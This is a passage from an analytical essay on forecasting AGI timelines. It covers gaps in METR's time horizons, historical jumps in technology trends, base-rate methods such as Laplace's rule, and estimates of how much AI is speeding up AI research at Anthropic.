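Impossible tasks could explain much of the 33-fold gap. METR chooses tasks that should have a solution, while a researcher may ask an agent to fix a problem with no fix or to find an effect that does not exist. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent then has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. If its odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, its horizon at 94% is a quarter of its horizon at 80%. Impossible tasks would then account for a factor of four, leaving a gap of about eightfold. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible,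 no agent could have an 80% horizon, however capable.

Anthropic's lead cannot explain the 33-fold figure, because Naam compared the same models on both sides. It might explain why the gap is four times as large when the comparison is with the best model on the trend. The conversion from ECI scores is a more serious weakness, because under Ho and colleagues' formula, an error of 0.2 units of capability, or about four months of progress, changes the estimated horizon by a factor of two.

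Another difference is that OpenAI's researchers mostly know their own code, while the people METR timed were new to the code they worked on. Witkin cites a test in which METR's own engineers fixed problems in METR's software 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired to set its human baseline times. If OpenAI's task lengths are based on how long its own researchers would take, this difference alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold.

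These explanations weaken Naam's figures as evidence that METR's measurements are wrong. They do less to show that AI is close to replacing researchers, because a company deciding whether to replace an employee will compare AI with someone who knows the job. AI also has further to go under definitions of AGI that compare it with experienced professionals.

Witkin suspects that familiarity with a project saves experts more time on long tasks than on short ones. If so, METR's long tasks are shorter than they look and the true trend is slower. If more skilled people worked on the harder tasks, a bias ErnestScribbler could not check, the true trend would be faster.

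For now, if the forecast is about real work, it seems reasonable to add about two years to any date taken from METR's trend and to allow a substantial chance of a much longer delay. The two years come from the size of the gap, and the delay could be much longer because the gap may be widening.

### Signs that would tell the two situations apart

Another record on a coding or mathematics test would be weak evidence of how far away AGI is, because people who think it is near and people who think it is far off both expect more such records. Impressive demonstrations are weak evidence too. Google's self-driving cars were already giving them in 2014, years before driverless taxis opened to the public.

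The most useful number is the 80% horizon on work that employees delegate. If OpenAI's rises from 12 minutes to about two hours by October 2027, agents are improving as fast on real work as on the tests, and AGI is probably closer than it looks. If it is still under 40 minutes, the argument that AGI is further off is stronger. The comparison would be much more convincing if OpenAI gave each new model the same sample of old tasks, since researchers could not then make the tasks harder as the agents improved.

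Changes in the pattern of failures would also help. If the 80% horizon caught up with the 50% horizon, that would mean AI is becoming reliable, not just more capable at its best. A large improvement on the inference software that OpenAI's agents now usually get wrong would be a similar sign, especially if the agents needed less human intervention.

The sign of judgment to look for is METR's researchers choosing to use a test that AI designed. One such test could be luck, but if they regularly preferred AI's designs to their own, it would be hard to argue that AI can't do this kind of work.

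Waymo's most informative milestone was taking the employee out of the car, because the company would bear the consequences of any mistake. The equivalent in an office is when a company stops checking AI's work on tasks where errors are expensive, and keeps that policy after the first serious error.

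## Allowing for sudden jumps

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend assume that it will continue. But the pace of AI progress roughly doubled in 2024, and in spring 2026 one company's scores rose as much in two months as they previously had in six. When a new model scores well above the trend line, forecasters have to decide whether the result is a one-off jump, the start of a faster trend or a flaw in the measurements.

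### Three things that look alike

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) has examples of all three from past technologies. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was a one-off jump. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but roughly 40 years passed before anyone built a larger one. Land speed records show a lasting change of slope, rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year just before jet-propelled cars appeared and by 164 afterwards. Two obscure cotton-cleaning machines, from 1747 and 1788, seem to have been more than a thousand years ahead of their time, but AI Impacts thinks this could easily be due to gaps in the early records.

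Suppose a trend is due to reach some target in 40 months, and a new model appears eight months ahead of the line. If that is a one-off jump, the target is now 32 months away. If the slope has doubled, it is about 16 months away, because the remaining 32 months of progress will take half as long. If the jump is an artefact, the target is still 40 months away. The difference between a one-off jump and a doubled slope grows with the distance to the target. For a target ten years away, a one-off jump still brings it forward by only eight months, while a doubled slope brings it forward by more than five years.

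One new model usually can't show which it is. A forecaster can start from how often other technologies have jumped.

### How often past technologies have jumped

AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the invention put the record 95 years ahead of the old trend.

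The researchers applied this method to 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years. Many were in patchy data, where a big gap between two points means little. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that caused a clear jump of more than a century.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
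| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
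| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |

Several of these jumps happened when steady progress passed a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster every year after 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they could, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace points out that someone tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted the 1957 jump, since a missile has to go extremely fast to cross an ocean.

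Trends in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, also had more jumps, averaging 4.6 per trend compared with 0.7 for all other measures. This suggests that a forecaster should expect fewer jumps in a broad index of AI ability than in a single skill.

The most useful finding for forecasters may be that jumps often coincide with a sharp change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had at least one such change, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but it is a reason not to assume that progress will return to its old pace after a jump.

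Clear jumps of over a century's progress happened about once per thousand years of each trend. This rate is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that might contain jumps. About a third of its trends had such a jump at some point, whereas *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimates the share at about four in 50 technologies.

These rates are hard to apply to AI because AI Impacts did not count jumps as small as two years of progress, which would still move a forecast of AGI by up to two years. It found no jump of over ten years in the two AI fields it examined, chess programs and image recognition, but a chess program in 2008 was about four years ahead of the trend.

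The size of a jump also depends on the curve a forecaster extends. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years early if ship size was growing exponentially. But the British warship sizes that AI Impacts used for comparison fit a curve that accelerates towards infinity in the late 1860s, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about whether AI's largest effects will come suddenly. Christiano expects smaller effects first, because a slightly worse version of an enormously valuable technology is usually quite valuable too, and people will build and sell that version first. He made this view specific in a 2018 essay, predicting that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

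Yudkowsky thinks a small change can have an enormous effect without a middling one first. Human brains are not very different from those of other apes, but only humans have gone to the Moon. Another of his examples is the nuclear chain reaction. If each splitting atom causes k more to split on average, one initial split leads to a total of

1 / (1 − k)

splits, as long as k is below 1. That is 10 splits when k is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once k passes 1, the reaction can keep growing until something stops it. A small, steady increase in k therefore has a sudden effect. But physicists who measured k could see it approaching 1, so even this jump was predictable for people who measured the right quantity.

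The historical cases offer some support for both views. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per weight, as Yudkowsky would expect, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in how much explosive power a given amount of money could buy. The first transatlantic telegraph cable fits Christiano's view better. It took 16 hours to send 98 words and worked for only about a month. A ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words.

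Since then, events in AI have mostly happened in the order Christiano expected. AI earned a lot of money before anyone built AGI. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. AI also did well at the Mathematical Olympiad, then solved lesser open problems, before it solved Navier–Stokes.

Events have fit Yudkowsky's view on timing better than Christiano's. Yudkowsky gave AI a better chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 than Christiano did, and smaller advances sometimes came only shortly before larger ones. AI solved Navier–Stokes only about four months after it disproved the unit distance conjecture. AI has had little visible effect on economic growth so far, so Christiano's four-year doubling has yet to begin. Their main disagreement, about what happens when AI can do nearly all AI research, is still untested.

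For a forecaster, then, smaller achievements are useful warnings, but it would be unwise to count on years of them.

### The faster pace since 2024

The clearest recent change in the rate of AI progress came in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses ECI scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a new record. Epoch AI fitted a single straight line to the records, then two lines that meet at a break, testing 5,000 possible dates for the break. The best fit had a break on 8 April 2024, with record scores rising by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

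Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also used tests that penalise the extra complexity. The two-line version still scored better in 80–90% of 2,000 random resamplings of the data. The size and date of the break are much less certain, with 90% intervals of 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Ho and colleagues also warn that their search for a single break is suited to a sudden change, while real accelerations may be more gradual.

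In April 2026 Epoch AI tested the idea in a way closer to real forecasting. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each one predicted the later part. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to all other models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of coding problems that models get only five attempts at and must solve without outside tools, showed no acceleration. But it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

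The timing is a little puzzling because OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, after Epoch AI's entire interval for the date of the break in the ECI. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* also finds an early break in METR's data, with a median date of about April 2024 and a 95th percentile in May, although Epoch AI's fit to the same data puts the break in October.

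Part of the answer may be that these methods require the two lines to meet, so they cannot show a jump. In newer figures from Epoch AI, the reasoning model o1-mini scored about four points more than the best other model released in September 2024. Reasoning models then improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the rest. If the steeper line starts four points higher and gains eight points a year on the other, the two lines meet six months earlier, in March 2024, when extended backwards. These methods would therefore show a jump in September as a change in slope in March.

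Long reasoning is probably only part of the explanation, because models without it also began improving faster. Their best score barely moved between March 2023 and February 2024, from 126.2 to 126.5, and then rose to 137.6 over the following year. Epoch AI notes that companies were also training models more heavily by rewarding correct answers, and some people suspect that this helped Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not reason at length.

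Lewis suspects that the ECI and METR's measure share a flaw, so the break could also be partly an artefact. Even so, anyone predicting the next scores should have used the steeper line.

Many forecasters did not allow for sudden jumps. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the slower and faster trends. For example, he predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year before that. Cotra's January 2026 forecast for METR's time horizon was too low for much the same reason.

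### Anthropic's jump in spring 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. The company keeps its own version of the ECI, based on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two*, the score rose from about 153 to about 161 between the two models, a gain that had previously taken about six months.

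Anthropic compared the slope of its scores before and after a possible break. The later slope was 1.86 times as steep with the break at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as steep with the break at Opus 4.6. The larger figure depends entirely on one new model. A simpler measure is Mythos Preview's distance above the old line, which was 5.8 points, or about five months of progress at the old pace of 13.6 points a year.

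Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers four explanations:

- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging behind on the ECI.
- Anthropic used an unusually large amount of computing power for training. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. This would bring future progress forward without making later progress faster.
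- AI was learning general skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors, that work on tasks of any length. Progress on long tasks would then keep accelerating.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

Todd found the first two most plausible. A reader objected to the third, arguing that a junior programmer who can handle tasks lasting several weeks cannot necessarily lead a project lasting years. On the fourth, Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

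The jump was also much clearer on some measures than others. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. But outside estimates of its score on the public ECI are roughly on trend. That index may give more weight to mathematics and less to long coding tasks.

Anthropic's next major release also scored close to the public trend. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 in November 2025, and adding 15.5 points a year gives 161.7 for 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. That model scored 162.5, a difference well within the margin of error. Whatever happened inside Anthropic, the rate of progress across the field did not visibly change a second time.

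Anthropic's later scores are harder to interpret. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were on the company's old trend, but they were less capable than Mythos Preview, so their scores don't measure the best the company could do. In July, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 162.1, which was above the old trend but only about a point higher than Mythos Preview's score in April. The old trend would have risen about four points in that time, so Anthropic's lead over it shrank by roughly half. That suggests a one-off jump. However, the company recalculates its scale with each release, and the margin of error is about five points either way. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that a later model was on the trend of the Mythos models, which suggests that at least some of the gain has lasted.

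The most sensible response is to count the jump as a few months of progress, mainly in coding and cybersecurity, and to give a small probability to a lasting change. A forecaster who assumed in April that Anthropic's new slope would continue would have been relying on evidence from a single model.

### Keeping both trends

When two trends are plausible, it is tempting to forecast something in between. METR's long-run doubling time is seven months and its recent one is about four. Over two years they give very different results:

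2^(24/7) ≈ 11 and 2^(24/4) = 64

If the horizon starts at 40 hours in November 2026, it will be about 430 hours two years later at the slow pace and about 2,560 at the fast one. The forecast midway between these, measured in doublings, is 26-fold growth, to about 1,050 hours. It will be wrong by a factor of 2.4 whichever pace is right.

Forecasters do better to keep both scenarios and give each a weight. If a forecaster gives the fast pace 70% and the slow pace 30%, the chance that the horizon will exceed a 2,000-hour work year by November 2028 is roughly 70%. Someone who kept only the middle forecast would expect the horizon to reach about half a work year by then, and would probably predict that it won't exceed a full one.

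Keeping both also makes it easier to learn from new measurements. Suppose the weights start at 50% each, and a measured horizon is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, or 0.6 doublings. If a new measurement lands exactly on the fast trend, it favours that trend by a factor of

e^(d²/2)

where d is the distance between the two trends divided by the typical error. After six months the trends are 0.64 doublings apart, so d is about 1.1 and the weight on the fast trend rises to 64%. After a year they are 1.29 doublings apart, and a single measurement raises it from 50% to 91%. A forecaster who began 2025 undecided could therefore have moved most of the way to the faster trend by the end of the year, which is about when Todd says he corrected his own forecasts.

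This method fails if none of the scenarios is correct. Todd admits to having given too little weight to a further acceleration, and adjusting the weights on two trends cannot reveal a third. The average can also mislead. With weights of 70% and 30%, average growth is 48-fold, which neither scenario predicts.

### Counting breakthroughs

A third scenario, in which another advance makes the trend steeper still, needs a probability too. One way to get it is to count past advances. Suppose a forecaster decides that two in the past ten years changed the slope of AI progress. They might choose the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, and the training methods behind reasoning models. Two in ten years is a rate r of 0.2 a year. If such advances arrive at random and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

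1 − e^(−rt)

For two years that is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%.

The chance depends heavily on which advances count. Counting only one in ten years lowers it to 18%, and counting four raises it to 55%. The rate of advances may also have changed, because far more people and money now go into AI research than ten years ago. The formula also doesn't estimate how large the next advance will be. Even the size of the last one is uncertain by more than a factor of two, judging by Epoch AI's interval for 2024.

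Forecasters can also easily count the same advance twice. METR's seven-month doubling time covers the years since 2019, so it already includes the effect of the 2024 break. A forecaster who adds a chance of new breakthroughs should add it to a trend measured since the last breakthrough. Even then, the next one may have already happened unnoticed. METR reported a faster trend only tentatively in March 2025, about a year after the estimated break.

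### Laplace's rule

Ten years is a short record, and a rate based on two events could easily be wrong. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases in the 18th century. If something has happened in s of n trials, and one knew nothing about its chances beforehand, the probability that it will happen in the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If there were two breakthroughs in ten years and each year counts as a trial, the rule gives a 3/12, or 25%, chance of a breakthrough in the next year. The chance of at least one in the next two years is 42%, compared with 33% from the simple rate. The rule's estimate is higher because the true rate might be well above the rate observed in those ten years.

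Laplace's rule also works for events that have never happened, but it can give absurd results. Researchers founded the field of AI at a conference in 1956. Applied at the start of that year, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Those probabilities are too high for a difficult technology, even for someone who knows very little about it.

Tom Davidson dealt with this problem in *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He replaced Laplace's starting probability of one half with a much lower one, based on how often other ambitious research projects succeed. If the starting probability is 1/N and n years have passed without success, the chance of success in the next m years is

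m / (N + n + m − 1)

By the end of 2020, AI researchers had been trying for 65 years. For the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, the formula gives the following.

| Starting probability per year | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% |
| 1/100 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% |

Davidson also tried counting research effort or computing power instead of years. Both were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain more trials than the same number of past years, which raised the probabilities. His central estimate was about 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

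The method's main weakness is that it deliberately ignores how close AI seems to be. With a starting probability of 1/300, at the end of 2020 it gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, and it now gives only 2.6%. The chance fell because the method counts the last six years as six more failures, even though AI's time horizon grew from seconds to about 40 hours over those years. The method is more useful for showing that even someone who distrusts every trend should give AGI a few percent chance over the next decade instead of zero.

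## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies use their own AI to build better AI. If the better AI then speeds up their research, this creates a feedback loop, and a line fitted to past progress will give dates that are too late. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This is the best evidence so far that the loop is already speeding up progress. But most of METR's evidence isn't public, and faster progress today doesn't show that the loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

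### What a feedback loop does to a forecast

A feedback loop changes the doubling time in two opposite ways. Each improvement gives researchers better AI to work with, which shortens the next doubling, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas, which lengthens the next doubling. If the first effect is larger, growth is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

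The table starts from METR's time horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026 and assumes that the first doubling takes 3.6 months.

| Each later doubling takes | Time to a work year (2,000 hours) | Time to ten work years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less time than the one before | 13 months | 16 months |
| 10% less | 16 months | 22 months |
| The same | 20 months | 32 months |
| 10% more | 26 months | 49 months |

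The dates in the top and bottom rows are about a year apart for a work year, but nearly three years apart for ten work years. The loop therefore matters most when forecasting abilities far beyond what AI has now.

In the top row, each doubling takes 20% less time than the last (3.6 months, 2.9 months, 2.3 months and so on), so infinitely many doublings would fit into 18 months (3.6 / 0.2). Real progress would hit some limit first, such as a shortage of chips. But progress could be extremely fast before then, which is what people mean by an intelligence explosion.

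Forecasters can easily count AI's contribution to AI research twice, as they can with past breakthroughs. METR's 3.6-month doubling time already includes the help that AI gave its developers, so a forecaster should add only the acceleration still to come.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free.

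The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025.

| METR's estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgment | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

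The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the interval covers only errors in each model's score. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 by changing its assumption about how task difficulty varies, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. As for the 1.4, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

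In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that Anthropic's jump in spring 2026 could have been a one-off, judging by released models alone. But METR also had scores for newer models that only Anthropic's staff could use, and these made a lasting change in the slope of the trend look more likely. A forecaster who had treated the jump as mostly a one-off should now give more weight to a lasting change.

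METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. But METR guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. As a possible mechanism, another researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try far more. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

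Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

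METR saw the hidden evidence and still would not have been surprised by a speedup factor of 1.3 or 3, so that evidence can't have been decisive. METR's estimate is also similar to Anthropic's own. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible.

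Anthropic has promised in its safety policy to treat it as a warning sign if AI progress becomes twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to it, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

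### How much faster the researchers must be working

Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the productivity of researchers. Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

The calculation starts from effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose computing power and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For the total to double from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, or three times as much as before. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as computing power, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for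 doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. This step assumes that AI sped up only the algorithms and that Anthropic's benchmark scores track effective compute.

Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in a formula that economists call Cobb–Douglas:

rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

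If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. Suppose the old pace required research effort (the square root in the formula) to double every year, and that ordinary hiring and new chips provided that doubling. At 2.5 times the pace, effort has to double 2.5 times a year, and AI has to provide the other 1.5 doublings. This takes three doublings of labour a year, because effort grows only with the square root of labour. An initial uplift of 6.25 would therefore have to reach about 10.5 after three months. Cotra's rough figure is 10, assuming that the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate.

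Uplift here means the factor by which AI speeds up everything a researcher does. By the test in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the uplift is four if Anthropic would be equally happy with technical staff who had no AI but could do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Hiring four times as many people would achieve less, because larger teams are harder to coordinate.

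The result depends heavily on METR's starting figure. The next table applies Cotra's first two steps across METR's range, assuming that algorithms previously contributed one to two times as much as computing power.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up needed in algorithms | Uplift needed in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2 to 3 |
| 1.7 | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4 to 6 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6 to 9 |
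| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 fits surprisingly well with the estimate of about 12 from Anthropic's staff. But that estimate came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

There is also reason to doubt an uplift as high as 10. To make someone ten times as fast, AI has to remove 90% of the time each piece of work takes. Yet OpenAI's agents finished only 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better, and AI can also add value by running experiments nobody would otherwise have tried. But the smaller uplifts in the table, which correspond to an overall speed-up below two, fit OpenAI's results better.

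### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model simulates the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. It first estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, then models how AI's growing help changes the pace of research after that. The original version estimated this requirement from METR's time horizons. Lifland and colleagues explain that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August 2026 they therefore added two other starting points: AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. All three starting points gave similar dates.

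They prefer coding uplift, and they extrapolate uplift minus one. An uplift of one means that AI gives no help at all, so subtracting one leaves only the part that comes from AI. If this part doubles every d months, the time until uplift reaches a target is

d × log₂((target − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target uplift of 20. The part of the uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

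The doubling time came partly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The uplift above 1 therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. Correcting for the unusually large jump to Mythos Preview lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo chose five months out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Even if staff overestimate their uplift, the growth they report will be roughly right as long as they overestimate by the same factor each time.

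The present uplift is much more uncertain. With the target and doubling time unchanged, it gives the following.

| Present coding uplift | Where the figure comes from | Time to an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR experiment | 44 months |
| 1.2 | High end of the same experiment | 33 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 13 months |

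METR's November figure was very unlikely under the model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the team's three, gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November.

A rough calculation shows why it was so low. With a doubling time of five months, an uplift of 2 in August grows to about 2.5 in November. Under Cotra's assumptions, an uplift of 2.5 makes overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, even if it applies to all research, not just coding. A speed-up of 1.7 requires an uplift of at least 4. Lifland and colleagues have looked for what went wrong in the model, but they call their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

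Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But about six weeks before METR's assessment, the safety report for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the figure at 1.5 or more.

When a measurement is this surprising, either the measurement or the model may be wrong. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of reporting a figure this high if the true speed-up were at least 1.7, and a 10% chance if it were lower. METR's result would then raise the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 from 4% to only 25%. The team became much more confident than that, which is reasonable only if they had never taken the model's 4% literally. Models leave things out, so a forecaster should usually start with a probability above 4% for an outcome like this.

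### Several methods that point to 2027

After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues used several simpler methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. In the table below, "research taste" means skill at choosing which experiments to run.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
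| Extend the uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing amount of uplift that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if software improvements alone can sustain the loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

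All the team's forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The methods agree partly because most of them rely on METR's estimate or on reports by Anthropic's staff. If Anthropic's progress is less unusual than it looks, several of the dates will move later. But the first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, and that omission would make their dates too late.

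The February date is the least reliable. Fewer than 4% of the model's runs reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November, and those that did tended to have extreme settings, which also produced fast progress afterwards. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because runs that match both figures accelerate less steeply.

The team's forecast also covers much more than coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to choose good experiments and interpret the results, and METR's researchers recently found that none of the tests AI designed for them were useful. The table's straight line for research taste is based on the assumption that this kind of judgment will keep improving at a steady rate. That could be right, but much less data supports it than supports METR's time horizon.

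### What experiments on uplift have found

Self-reports are a poor substitute for measurement. From February to June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to choose tasks from their own projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them faster.

That result is out of date, since AI has improved a great deal. METR (2026) tried to update it in an experiment that began in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones did over 800 tasks in total. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and by 4% for the new ones. These figures correspond to the uplifts of 1.2 and 1.04 in the table of coding uplift.

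METR thinks both figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that took two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

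Leaving a few tasks out of an experiment can hide most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take ten hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. All ten take 110 hours without AI and 92 with it, an uplift of 1.2. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the experiment will find no uplift.

Company surveys are a weak measure of how much AI speeds up work, because staff who use it all day have little recent experience of working without it. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Output figures can also be misleading. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times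 as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

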